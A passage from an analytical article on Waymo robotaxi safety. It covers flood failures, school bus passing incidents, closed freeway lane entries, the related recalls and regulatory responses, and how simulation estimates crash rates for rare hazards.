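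The Poisson method assumes that events are independent, so shared failures require a wider confidence interval than it gives. If events arrive in groups of $n$, the standard error of the count is about $\sqrt{n}$ times what the Poisson formula gives, so groups of four double it. The assumption is mostly reasonable for the crashes already in Waymo's record, because a crash involving a speeding SUV in San Francisco is unrelated to one involving a motorcyclist in Tempe. It is much less reasonable for a hazard that affects a whole city's fleet in one afternoon.

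The problem is worst before any serious injury has occurred. No public report describes a serious injury in a flooded Waymo. By the rule of three, zero events are compatible with a long-run average of up to three over the same distance. Adding three crashes to the three serious crashes already counted would make the reduction about 90%. But if a bad storm seriously injured people in five cars at once, the rule would apply to storms instead of crashes. The average could then be up to three such storms, or 15 injury crashes, and the reduction could be as low as 69%.

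For floods, the number of storms is a better measure of sample size than the number of miles. Waymo's cars may have driven hundreds of millions of miles, but there may have been only a few dozen serious storms in that time, and the cars were kept off the road for some of them. A single bad storm could lower the headline figure from 95% to 86% in one release, even though the risk had been there all along.

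Sharing one program also has an advantage, because a company that finds the cause of a software failure can, in principle, remove it from every car. Waymo applied its interim limits to all 3,791 cars on the day of the San Antonio flood. Texas has to warn its drivers one at a time, and many of them ignore the warning. A human mistake that kills someone at a crossing this year will probably kill someone there again.

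### Does only total harm matter?

Waymo's best defense against criticism over floods is that its cars prevent far more harm than they cause. In March 2026, Waymo estimated that its service was preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. A person spared a serious injury at an intersection matters as much as a person hurt in a flood, even though nobody will ever know who was spared. Waymo also cites a RAND Corporation modeling study in which deploying a system slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for a much safer one.

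In the invented example, the fleet would still have avoided 54 serious crashes instead of 55. The total-harm argument is right that the fleet shouldn't be shut down over floods, because its riders would go back to ordinary drivers and more people would be hurt.

A good average doesn't show that the cars should drive in a particular storm. That depends on the harm from those extra miles, which barely affects the average. For example, Waymo paused service in the Bay Area on November 23. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, announced the pause the night before, as St. Clair (2026) reported in *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*. We can roughly estimate how many serious crashes such a pause fails to prevent. If the Bay Area has 30% of the fleet's miles, as it does over the whole record, Waymo drives about 174,000 miles there in a day. The city's baseline is 0.39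 serious crashes per million miles, against 0.02 for Waymo, so losing a day of service means about 0.06 more serious crashes. If each flood failure has a 1-in-100 chance of causing serious injury, the pause is worth it if the storm would otherwise put more than about six cars into deep water.

That estimate assumes that riders would otherwise go by car with an average driver on an average day. Some would stay home, as the city had asked, which makes the pause cheaper. Others would take an Uber through the same floods, which makes it more expensive. Either way, total harm is an argument for working out when to stop, and a company that took it seriously would do this sum for every storm. (A pause works by cutting the encounter rate to zero. The failure rate per encounter is unchanged when the cars come back.)

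Engineers have limited time, and they might well spare more people by working on front-to-rear collisions, which make up 88 of the fleet's 183 injury crashes, than by working on floods. This holds only as long as floods stay rare. If a Texas city brought one impassable road every 200,000 miles, with the other invented numbers unchanged, floods would add 0.025 serious cases per million miles. Human drivers in Austin have 0.17 from all causes, so the flood failures alone would cut Waymo's reduction by about 15 percentage points.

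One common reason for giving a particular failure separate weight is that it was preventable. That is a fair criticism of the San Antonio incident because the car had detected the water, even though human drivers make the same mistake. The complaint that any competent driver would have known better applies more easily to passing a stopped school bus. Another reason is repetition. A driver who enters a flood has seldom done it before, but a company that runs the same software in thousands of cars learns from the first incident what the others might do. Waymo's cars had already become stuck in Phoenix in 2025, which makes each later stranding harder to excuse.

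The third reason is that passengers bear a risk they can't control. Someone riding in a Waymo can ask it to pull over but can't brake or steer. The same is true in any taxi, and a rider who picks a Waymo over an average human driver is probably choosing a much lower risk overall. But a passenger in an ordinary cab who sees the water can shout at the driver, which could help if the car is approaching a flood slowly, though it would be useless in most crashes.

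Giving flood injuries extra weight changes the totals less than either side might expect. In the original example, counting each flood injury 10 times has the same effect as raising the injury chance from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, and the weighted reduction in injuries is still 83%. A flood injury would have to count about 80 times as much as any other for the fleet's advantage over human drivers to disappear. These three reasons therefore justify requiring a fix, but they are weak grounds for preferring human drivers. American recall law works in much the same way. Waymo's good crash record was no reason to avoid a recall, and the company recalled its entire fleet over an incident that hurt nobody.

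### What a real comparison would need

Waymo could settle much of this by publishing how often its cars met impassable water and what they did each time. Failures per encounter are far more common than injuries, so this count would give an answer quickly. If the cars failed in 68 of 136 encounters, the failure rate would be 50%, give or take about eight points. If an update halved that rate, the improvement would be clear over the next 136 encounters, while the expected number of serious cases would drop from 0.7 to 0.3, a change too small to detect. A hundred encounters without a failure, spread over many storms, would put the rate below about 3%.

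Counting encounters accurately is hard because a log built from the car's own detections leaves out any water it failed to detect. Suppose the cars encounter 100 impassable floods, detect 80 and stop at all of them, and drive into the 20 they don't detect. The log would show 80 encounters and no failures, when the true failure rate is 20%. Waymo would have to check its logs against other evidence, such as stalled cars, requests for help from remote staff, stream gauges, and police reports of closed roads. It would also need a fixed definition of "impassable", perhaps a depth and a current speed, that doesn't depend on the car's own estimate.

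For each encounter, Waymo should report the city, the type of road, the software version, whether anyone was aboard, and whether the car turned away, stopped in a lane or drove into the water. Stopping in a lane should be included because it's also a failure, as drivers on Oak Street found. Waymo would also need to publish its miles during heavy rain and the hours it paused service, so that readers could tell whether the cars had handled floods better or had just stayed in the depot.

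NHTSA's crash data can't supply any of this, since they don't include mileage. According to NHTSA, operators can also ask the agency to keep three details of a crash confidential: the system version, the written account, and whether the car was within its operating domain. Outsiders would most want to see these details when a car is caught in a flood.

The comparison also needs a count for human drivers. A camera and a depth gauge at a low-water crossing could record how many drivers arrived when the water was too deep and how many drove in anyway. Waymo's cars could collect similar data, because their sensors record the vehicles around them. When a Waymo stops in front of a flooded street, its sensors can record whether the next 20 drivers turn back, which would allow a comparison between Waymo and human drivers at the same water on the same night.

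## Judging whether a fix worked: school buses and closed freeway lanes

Tracking how often cars meet a hazard and how they respond is also the way to judge whether a fix worked. Two failures besides the floods, illegally passing stopped school buses and entering closed freeway lanes, are documented well enough in public records to try this. The test has five steps.

1. Define the failure by what the car did, so that the count doesn't depend on the company's explanation of the cause.
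2. Find the dates on which the fix reached the cars.
3. Count the failures before and after, with the same people counting in the same way.
4. Divide each count by the number of times the cars met the hazard.
5. Work out whether the fix changed how the cars respond or only kept them away from the hazard.

Waymo's flood remedy so far only limits where and when its cars drive, so it can't pass the last step. The school bus remedy is a better test because Waymo changed the software and kept the cars on the same streets.

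### Cars that stopped for a school bus, then drove on

On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo car came out of a side street in Atlanta beside a school bus that was letting children off. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near the children, and down its other side. *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures* (Wessling, 2025) reports that a local television station broadcast a video of the incident. NHTSA opened an investigation in October based on that one report. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA reasoned that a fleet driving about two million miles a week had very probably done the same thing before.

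Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its system includes a feature that keeps the car from blocking "priority vehicles", such as city buses and school buses. In a software release dated August 20, 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, Waymo changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the system sometimes treated a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove off to clear the path. The feature was older than the release and, by Waymo's account, had not caused this behavior before, so the problem could not have shown up in the millions of miles driven with earlier versions.

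Waymo's engineers found the problem in October while investigating a rise in the rate at which its cars passed school buses. Between November 5 and 17, the company installed new software that prioritizes staying stopped for a bus over moving out of its way. On December 2, its Safety Board reviewed the issue, including how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and decided on a recall. So Waymo has calculated its own rate and looked at a human one, but it hasn't published either.

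### What Austin's count shows

The public counts of these incidents measure different things.

| Source of the count | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's recall filing | 12 | Citations that Waymo linked to the defect, September 25 to November 14, 2025 |
| Austin school district, November 2025 | 19 | Illegal passes in Austin that the district documented |
| Austin school district, by early January 2026 | 20 | The same, updated |
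| Atlanta public schools | 6 | Violations that the schools recorded |
| NHTSA, November 2026 | 8 | Citations from the Austin district |

Much of the spread in the counts is probably because a bus camera can record a violation that never leads to a citation, and Waymo can decide that a citation had a different cause. Some counts are also out of date. Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) gave a count of 20 on January 6, and the district reported two more incidents the following week, so the total was at least 22. News reports in November 2026 still gave 19. In one of the 19, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

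The district said that at least five of the 19 incidents happened after Waymo told it about a fix, but the date it was counting from is unclear. techyes' *Waymo school buses probe* dates the district's letter November 20, three days after the update reached the last car. If the district was counting from November 17, five incidents happened in four school days, a much worse rate than before. More likely, it was counting from some point in the rollout, when only some cars had the new software.

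On that reading, Austin's numbers give rough incident rates before and after the fix. The table is based on the assumptions that the first 14 incidents all came after the faulty release spread in mid-September and that the schools took the usual holidays. The last row uses the three later incidents with known dates, on December 1, January 12 and January 14.

| Period | School weeks | Known incidents | Incidents per school week |
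|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-September to November 4, before the update | 7.4 | 14 | 1.9 |
| November 5 to 20, during and just after the rollout | 2.4 | 5 | 2.1 |
| November 21 to January 14, after the update | 4.6 | 3 | 0.7 |

The rate fell by about two thirds from the first row to the last. Luck alone would produce a drop that large about 6% of the time, so the update probably helped, but it didn't end the problem. The rates are per week because nobody outside Waymo and NHTSA knows how many stopped buses the cars met. The true improvement was larger than the table suggests if the Austin fleet was growing, and smaller if the district missed some later incidents.

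The district had asked Waymo to stop driving in Austin at the hours when children board and leave school buses. On November 24, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, emailed the company to ask whether it had done so or planned to (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused the district's request. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company considered its software fixes sufficient. Waymo also said the fixes had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*).

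Austin's numbers are compatible with that claim, but they don't justify the refusal. Pausing for two or three hours on school days would have been a minor disruption, and Waymo could have lifted the pause once it had evidence that the cars stayed stopped. The refusal does make the later figures more useful, though, because the cars kept meeting buses, so any fall in incidents probably came from better driving.

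### A remote assistant's wrong answer

One of the January incidents was caused by a remote worker's error, which the recall did not mention. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates accidents. Just before 8 a.m. on January 12, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students on the other side of an undivided street. The car then sent a remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

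Waymo defines the defect as the system wrongly deciding that it is blocking the bus, so this incident arguably doesn't count against the fix. It does count under the law's definition, and the danger to a child stepping off a bus is the same either way. Failures should therefore be counted by what the car did. Otherwise a company could truthfully report that it had eliminated a defect while its cars kept doing the same thing for other reasons.

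The right next fix still depends on the cause. The November software could make the car wait longer, but it couldn't correct a person who misread the scene. Waymo might require a second opinion before a car passes a bus, or have the car wait without asking. Waiting too long for a bus with broken lights would annoy other drivers, but it is much less dangerous than driving past children.

### Are people any better?

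Waymo has said the update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. The January 12 incident gives this some support, because five human drivers passed the bus as well as the Waymo. Three passed in the lane next to the bus, one passed on the Waymo's side of the street before the remote worker had replied, and one followed the Waymo past the bus.

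That covers one bus on one morning, and stop-arm cameras flag only the drivers who break the law. A fair comparison would also include the drivers who obey it. It should count only the first vehicle to arrive in each lane, because a driver stuck behind a stopped car has no chance to pass the bus.

An example with invented numbers shows how much data this would take. Suppose human drivers are first in a lane 10,000 times in a school term and drive on 200 times, or 2%. Waymo's cars are first 400 times and drive on four times, or 1%. Waymo's rate is half the human rate, but at the human rate its cars would be expected to have eight violations, and they would have four or fewer by luck about one time in 10. With 1,600 Waymo encounters and 16 violations, the same 1% rate would be convincing.

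Austin's school buses carry several cameras, so the district may already have much of the data on human drivers. Waymo's sensors could supply the data on its own cars. Until someone combines the two, the claim that Waymo's cars do better than people is plausible but untested. Doing better than people is also a low standard, since the January footage suggests that people often break this law.

### NHTSA's recall query

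On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the agency's notice, in which NHTSA found "a large number of reported incidents" and said that "a majority" came after November 17, 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the fix. The agency will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The total number of incidents is confidential. If it includes the 12 citations in Waymo's recall filing, a majority means at least 13 incidents came after the fix.

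"A majority came afterward" sounds like proof that the fix failed. Whether it is depends on how long NHTSA kept counting, because the cars have had far more time to fail since the fix than they had before it. If $s$ is the share of incidents that came after the fix, then

$$\frac{\text{rate after}}{\text{rate before}} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{\text{miles before}}{\text{miles after}}$$

Waymo's published totals imply that its cars drove about 3.3 million miles a week in late 2025 and 3.9 million in 2026. At those rates, and leaving out school holidays, they drove about 30 million miles between the faulty release and the end of the rollout. In total after the rollout, they drove about 30 million miles by the end of January, 55 million by the end of March, and 135 million by November 6. The table gives the rate after the fix as a multiple of the rate before it.

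| Share of incidents after the fix | If NHTSA counted to the end of January | To the end of March | To November 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 85% | 5.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 |

The phrase "a majority" is consistent with either a 70% improvement or a rate several times worse. NHTSA could resolve the ambiguity by publishing two counts and two dates. Miles driven are also a poor substitute for the number of encounters with school buses, which depends on the time of day and the neighborhood.

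In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter of December 3, 2025, NHTSA told Waymo to state how many times each car had "encountered a stopped school bus", which is the right denominator for a failure rate. It also asked for the software version in each incident and any part that remote assistance played. With complete answers, NHTSA could calculate a failure rate for each version and separate software errors from human ones. None of those figures is public.

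In response to news of the query, Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. If that count is complete, it is good evidence of improvement. The 12 citations in Waymo's recall filing came at about 1.6 a week, a pace that would have produced more than 30 in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and November 6. Zero is far below that, even if police and school districts became less willing to write tickets.

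But the statement implies that citations continued until March, four months after the remedy. So later changes probably contributed to the improvement, and the remedy that Waymo reported as complete in the recall wasn't enough by itself.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo has recalled its cars twice for driving into closed parts of freeways. In the amended notice for the first recall, which NHTSA received in July 2026, Waymo described 13 cars entering construction zones. On April 11, one in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp, and five more did so on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it improved how it learned about closures and responded to them. On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said that its system had either failed to recognize the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards.

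Cones are usually less dangerous than a fast car in the next lane, but a closed lane can contain workers and parked machinery. A system that weighs only what it can see at that moment may therefore underestimate the risk. Some of these cars had passengers, including a couple in San Francisco whose Waymo sped through a construction zone in May with police in pursuit, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

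Waymo took its cars off freeways on May 19 and began installing new software on June 16. The update was meant to recognize construction zones better, give them more weight, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations so cars would avoid planned closures, and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that entered one. Freeway trips resumed on June 25, four days before the last car received the software. The filing doesn't show whether any car used a freeway without it.

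Between October 1 and November 6, eight more Waymos drove into closed lanes. Waymo changed its software on November 6 to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the second recall notice, which Wilkins quotes. Three days later, three cars entered lanes marked as closed with cones. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries.

A before-and-after rate for the June fix depends heavily on the dates chosen.

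| Periods compared | Before | After | Change in entries per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1 to May 19, and June 25 to November 11 | 13 in 20 weeks | 11 in 20 weeks | 16% lower |
| April 11 to May 19, and October 1 to November 9 | 13 in 5.6 weeks | 11 in 5.7 weeks | 17% lower |
| April 11 to May 19, and June 25 to November 11 | 13 in 5.6 weeks | 11 in 20 weeks | 76% lower |

The apparent success in the last row rests on an unfair comparison, which starts the "before" period on the day of the first known failure and the "after" period on the day the cars returned. Companies usually fix things after a run of bad luck or bad conditions, so failures tend to become less frequent afterward even if the fix did nothing. The other two rows use the same method for both periods and show little change.

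Even those rows are weak evidence. The 13 early entries happened on only three days, and several cars probably made the same mistake at the same closure, so the sample may amount to a handful of construction sites. Waymo's notice mentions "other events" without counting them. Waymo hasn't published its freeway miles, which may have grown between spring and fall. If they doubled, the rate per mile fell by more than half. The cars may also have improved more than the table suggests if road crews closed more lanes in October than in April.

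The right denominator is the number of closed lanes and ramps that the cars came to. These should be easier to count than flooded roads or stopped buses, because highway agencies schedule much of the work in advance. Waymo could match its cars' routes with the agencies' closure records, including closures the cars failed to notice, and publish the share that its cars entered. It would have to count emergency closures separately, because they aren't scheduled.

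The June software was meant to change how the cars drive, while the November 6 change was meant to keep them away from closures. The November change failed three days later, as the weather limits had in Atlanta.

### California's ban and the new recalls

California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's permits on November 11, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The department's examples were three cars that entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, presumably the three of November 9, and a Waymo on Interstate 280 that tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. Rivers reports that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder before the officers blocked it.

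*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order covers both commercial service and driverless testing. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* adds that the order will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems. Waymo therefore cannot use new driverless freeway miles in the state to prove that a fix works. It can use simulation, closed tracks and, apparently, cars with a human at the wheel. Tests with a human driver can undercount failures, because the driver may take over before a failure happens.

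Waymo also withdrew from freeways in its other markets, and on November 19 it filed two recalls. The closed-lane recall, 26E086, covers its fifth- and sixth-generation systems and has no final remedy. As with the pauses for storms, a winter without incidents would not be evidence of a fix if the cars were off the freeways.

The other recall concerns Waymo cars that could fail to stay stopped when a police officer signaled them by hand to do so. Waymo had already installed an update, according to The Machine Record. The failure resembles the school bus defect, in which the car stops correctly but starts moving again too soon. A test that checked only whether cars stop would miss both defects. To judge the update, Waymo would need to count how often its cars met an officer directing traffic, and record how long each car waited and what made it move.

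### What regulators can compel

NHTSA's strongest everyday power is to demand information. In a December 2025 letter, it warned Waymo that failing to answer promptly and fully could cost the company up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. NHTSA could also seek an injunction. In a recall query, NHTSA uses the same power to question a remedy and can then demand a new or wider recall. Federal law also allows it to hold a hearing on whether a company has met its duty to fix a defect and, if it hasn't, to order specific action.

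NHTSA's powers work slowly. Its query into the school bus fix opened almost a year after Waymo finished installing the fix, and Waymo says the problem had largely gone away by then. The company also drafts the description of its own defect and chooses the remedy, which NHTSA doesn't have to approve before the cars use it. Topka's email asked whether Waymo had stopped driving near Austin's schools, but didn't order it to stop.

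California can act faster because Waymo needs its permission to operate there. Its restriction took effect two days after the last closed-lane entries and limited where the cars drive rather than addressing the software's design. Acting this quickly meant the state had to judge from a few incidents, with no published rate. That was a reasonable basis for a temporary limit, because road workers would have been at risk while the state waited for a statistically significant result, but it would be a weak basis for a permanent ban.

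### Counting recalls

The recall sizes reported in the press vary widely, partly because Waymo's fleet has grown. The flood recall and the four discussed here compare as follows.

| Recall | Filed | Vehicles | Change to the driving | Limit on exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, 25E084 | December 2025 | 3,067 | New software | None announced |
| Floods, 26E026 | May 2026 | 3,791 | Still in development | Weather and map limits |
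| Freeway construction, 26E035 | June 2026 | 3,871 | New software | Better avoidance of planned closures |
| Closed freeway lanes, 26E086 | November 2026 | 4,488 | Still in development | No freeway driving |
| Police hand signals | November 2026 | 4,488 | New software | None announced |

The vehicle counts add up to 19,705, more than four times the size of the fleet, because each recall covers most of the same cars. One report that The Machine Record lists gave 3,871 vehicles for the November recalls, but that is the June figure, which the reporter probably took from the older filing. The number of recalls can mislead too. NHTSA received one version of the June recall on June 17 and an amended version on July 2, but both belong to recall 26E035. The two freeway recalls have separate numbers although they describe nearly the same failure.

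The school bus recall took no robotaxis off the road, because every car had received the new software three weeks before Waymo filed. Campus Safety Magazine wrongly wrote that it "removed 3,067 robotaxis from the road". The recall query covers 2,895 vehicles, 172 fewer than the recall, possibly because some cars have since left the fleet.

The number of recalls is also a poor measure of how safely a company drives. Waymo would have had fewer if it had ignored the school bus problem or handled the freeway defect with an unannounced software update. A better measure is how many recalls address the same behavior as an earlier one, and by that measure the freeway fix has the worst record of the five.

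## How operators look for rare hazards and limit exposure to them

All five recalls came after Waymo's cars had failed on public roads. To prevent such failures, an operator has to find hazards its cars seldom meet, decide which to work on, and keep the cars away from those they can't yet handle.

### Finding hazards

Fleet monitoring catches a hazard after a few cars have encountered it. Before the first freeway recall, Waymo's Field Safety Committee began meeting on April 20, the day after five cars drove into closed ramps in Phoenix, according to the notice published by NHTSA. One car had made the same mistake on April 11, but Waymo's chronology lists no earlier meeting, so that error alone apparently didn't prompt a review. The Safety Board reviewed the problem on June 1, asked for more information and decided on a recall a week later.

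Once engineers know what a failure looks like, they can search the fleet's recorded drives for similar near misses, such as cars that turned away from a closed ramp at the last moment. Requests for remote assistance can help as well, because they show where the software was uncertain. US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about these requests and published replies from companies including Tesla, Waymo and the driverless-truck company Aurora (2026). Waymo wrote that it tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing. Engineers could use the same data to find streets where the software has difficulty.

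Driving logs contain only situations the fleet has encountered. Reconstructing human drivers' crashes can add others, as Waymo did when it simulated how its system would have handled fatal crashes in Chandler. A similar study of drownings at Texas creek crossings would give Waymo realistic flood scenarios, including the road, the time of day and sometimes the water depth.

Engineers can flood a stretch of closed track to a measured depth and send a car toward it at 40 mph, whereas the depth of the water on a public road may be unknown. Track water is clean and still unless staff add mud and a current, and each run takes time to set up, so engineers can test only a small number of floods this way. They use simulation to cover more.

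### How a simulator builds a scene

The simplest simulator replays a recorded drive and lets new software control the car. This works until the new software drives differently. If the original car drove on and the simulated one stops, the recorded camera images show the wrong view, and the driver behind, who never had to brake in the recording, drives through the simulated car. The simulator therefore has to redraw the scene from the car's new position and make other road users react.

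One method builds a three-dimensional model of the street from the recording, but the images degrade when the car goes somewhere the original cameras didn't see. In February, Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model, which generates the missing views instead. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large set of videos to generate interactive environments. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images.

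Engineers can alter a recorded scene by changing the car's route, rearranging the road and the traffic, or typing an instruction to change, for example, the time of day or the weather. They can also generate a scene from scratch or convert an ordinary dashcam video into simulated sensor data. At each step, the driving software responds to the generated data, the simulated car moves, and the model generates what the sensors would record next. Large models are too slow for testing on a huge scale, so Waymo trains smaller versions of them for that purpose, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025).

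One of the February demonstrations shows a suburban cul-de-sac under still water with furniture floating in it, so Waymo could generate flood scenes about two months before its car went into the creek in San Antonio. But the post doesn't report how the driving software responded to the flood, or any pass rate. The San Antonio car faced a harder problem, a flooded 40 mph road at night. It is hard to tell whether dark water is four inches or four feet deep without an obvious sign such as floating furniture.

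A generated flood is a fair test only if it gives the software the same bad data a real flood would, including the gaps and false objects that water causes in lidar readings. Genie's videos show what floods look like to a camera but contain no lidar data, so unless Waymo's own cars have recorded enough floods, the model's simulated lidar readings may be inaccurate. A car could then pass in simulation and fail on the road. The post also describes camera and lidar output but not radar.

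Engineers could check by having a person drive a sensor-equipped car up to real floods, generating the same scenes, and comparing the software's depth estimates for the real and generated versions. The dashcam tool could add many more floods, since people post videos of them after big storms, although it is seldom clear from a video how deep the water was.

### Estimating a crash rate in simulation

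Dangerous events are as rare in a faithful simulation as on the road, so most simulated miles would teach engineers nothing. The usual solution is to make the events more common and then correct for it. If a type of event has probability $p$ per mile in real traffic and $q$ in the simulator, each crash it causes counts as only $p/q$ of a crash:

$$\text{crash rate} \approx \frac{1}{\text{simulated miles}} \sum_{\text{crashes}} \frac{p}{q}$$

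Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously once every 10,000 miles on real roads and once every 10 miles in the simulator. In 1,000 simulated miles, the car meets 100 such drivers and hits four. Each crash counts as one thousandth of a crash because the simulator makes these drivers 1,000 times as common, so the estimate is four crashes per million miles. If the simulator used the real rate, engineers would have to simulate a million miles to see four crashes.

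*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source simulator that works on this principle. It starts with traffic modeled on real driving and adds events such as jaywalking pedestrians, aggressive drivers and lane closures. It also adjusts their frequency during the drive, so that several unlikely events can happen in a row. In one simulated case, a driver cut in front of the automated car, which braked to a stop and then pulled away so slowly that the car behind hit it. Waymo's most common injury crash is also a front-to-rear collision, so its engineers would want to find sequences like this one.

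The team, mostly from the University of Michigan, tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 simulated drives that took 936 hours of computing time. They estimated 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. Their human figure, 1.86 per million miles, appears to count crashes instead of crashed vehicles. Using the rate for crashed vehicles would lower the ratio to roughly 1,300. That is still a very large gap, but it describes a research system and doesn't show how Waymo's would perform.

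The experiment also gave the software perfect information about the objects and traffic lights around it, so it tested only planning. A flood test of this kind would not test whether the software can detect water or judge its depth. The paper also doesn't compare its estimate with Autoware's crash rate on real roads, which would be the best evidence that the method works.

For floods, the correction has another weakness, because nobody knows $p$. If floods are 10 times as common as engineers assume, the estimated crash rate from floods will be 10 times too low. The failure rate per encounter doesn't depend on $p$. Four crashes in 100 cut-ins is a 4% failure rate, however often people cut in. So for a rare hazard, the more useful result from a simulator is how often the car fails when it meets the hazard, and engineers should separately estimate how often it meets one.

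### From test results to a release

Before a release, an operator can run the old and new software through the same scenes and look for any the new version handles worse. If the new version passes 300 flood scenes without a failure, the rule of three puts its failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. That holds only if the scenes resemble the floods the cars will meet and are independent of one another, and 300 versions of one flooded street that differ only in the sky are closer to a single test.

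Such a comparison can miss a defect like the school bus one, which Waymo found only after the faulty release was on the road. Either the release tests had too few scenes in which a car had to keep waiting for a bus, or the simulated scenes didn't trigger the mistaken predictions. Engineers can add each failure found on the road to the tests for every later release, which should at least stop the same defect from coming back.

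### Choosing which hazards to work on

A simple way to rank hazards is by the harm each adds per mile, calculated the same way as for floods. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Hazard | Encounters per million miles | Failure rate | Chance that a failure seriously injures someone | Serious-injury crashes per billion miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school bus | 500 | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 |
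| Closed lane or ramp | 50 | 2% | 1 in 500 | 2 |
| Impassable water | 0.5 | 50% | 1 in 100 | 2.5 |

Water ranks first here, although the cars meet stopped school buses 1,000 times as often. But any of these inputs could easily be wrong by a factor of five, so the ranking is uncertain. An operator can then decide what to do first by considering how easily it can avoid each hazard. It can avoid many planned lane closures with a few detours while engineers work on the software. It can't plan a detour around a police officer who steps into the road and starts directing traffic.

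Waymo doesn't publish a ranking of hazards, but its filings and posts show several that it is working on. The newest is police hand signals, the subject of one of November's recalls, described in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Its work on dark traffic signals followed a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, which Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes.

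| Hazard | What Waymo has done | Source | Can the operator know where it will be? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency scenes | Improved how cars respond to emergency vehicles near freeway work | NHTSA | Sometimes, from city alerts |
| Work zones | New software and better avoidance of planned closures | NHTSA | Usually, if the work is planned |
| School buses | Cars give priority to staying stopped | NHTSA | Roughly, from routes and school hours |
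| Dark traffic signals | Gives cars information about regional power cuts | Waymo | Soon after the power fails |
| Water | Weather limits and map changes, with a final remedy in development | NHTSA | At known low spots, but not where a drain clogs |
| Snow | Generated scenes, including a snowy Golden Gate Bridge | Waymo | Usually, from forecasts |
| Hand signals | A recall | Claims Journal | Rarely |

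### Weather triggers, maps, smaller fleets and pauses

A weather trigger restricts the cars when rainfall, a forecast or an official alert crosses a threshold. A more cautious threshold misses fewer floods but stops service more often. Suppose a city has 50 days of heavy rain a year and roads flood on five of them. A cautious trigger might stop service on 30 days, including all five flood days, while a looser one might stop it on 10, including four of the flood days. Avoiding the fifth flood would then mean 20 more days without service. Even a cautious trigger fails if the water arrives before the alert, as happened in Atlanta.

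Map exclusions disrupt service less, because the cars can keep running and route around a few roads. They fail when the map is out of date or the information doesn't reach the car in time. In April, the six cars in Phoenix drove into planned construction zones even though advance notice existed. San Francisco sends robotaxi companies "avoid the area" messages during fires and other emergencies, and the city's fire and emergency departments want Waymo to connect these messages directly to its software. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo's incident response manager, Sam Cooper, wouldn't commit to that at a hearing in March.

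Running fewer cars reduces the number that can get stuck, but it also means fewer rides and longer waits, and each remaining car is as likely to fail as before. Waymo cut its Bay Area fleet before the November storm, and some cars still got stuck. Limiting how many cars gather in one neighborhood might help more. After the July 4 fireworks, dozens of Waymos were stranded in traffic in San Francisco's Presidio and some ran out of power (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). One with passengers aboard drove over a lit firework, but nobody was hurt.

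A pause reduces exposure more than any other measure, but it also takes away the most service and doesn't take full effect immediately. Cars already on the road have to park or drive back to a depot, perhaps through the hazard that prompted the pause. In a flood, they might have to cross several wet underpasses. The best evidence of this delay comes from the December 2025 power cut, when the city recorded most of its problems with robotaxis after Waymo had stopped taking riders.

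### Remote assistance and San Francisco's power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and some cars waited at intersections for a reply.

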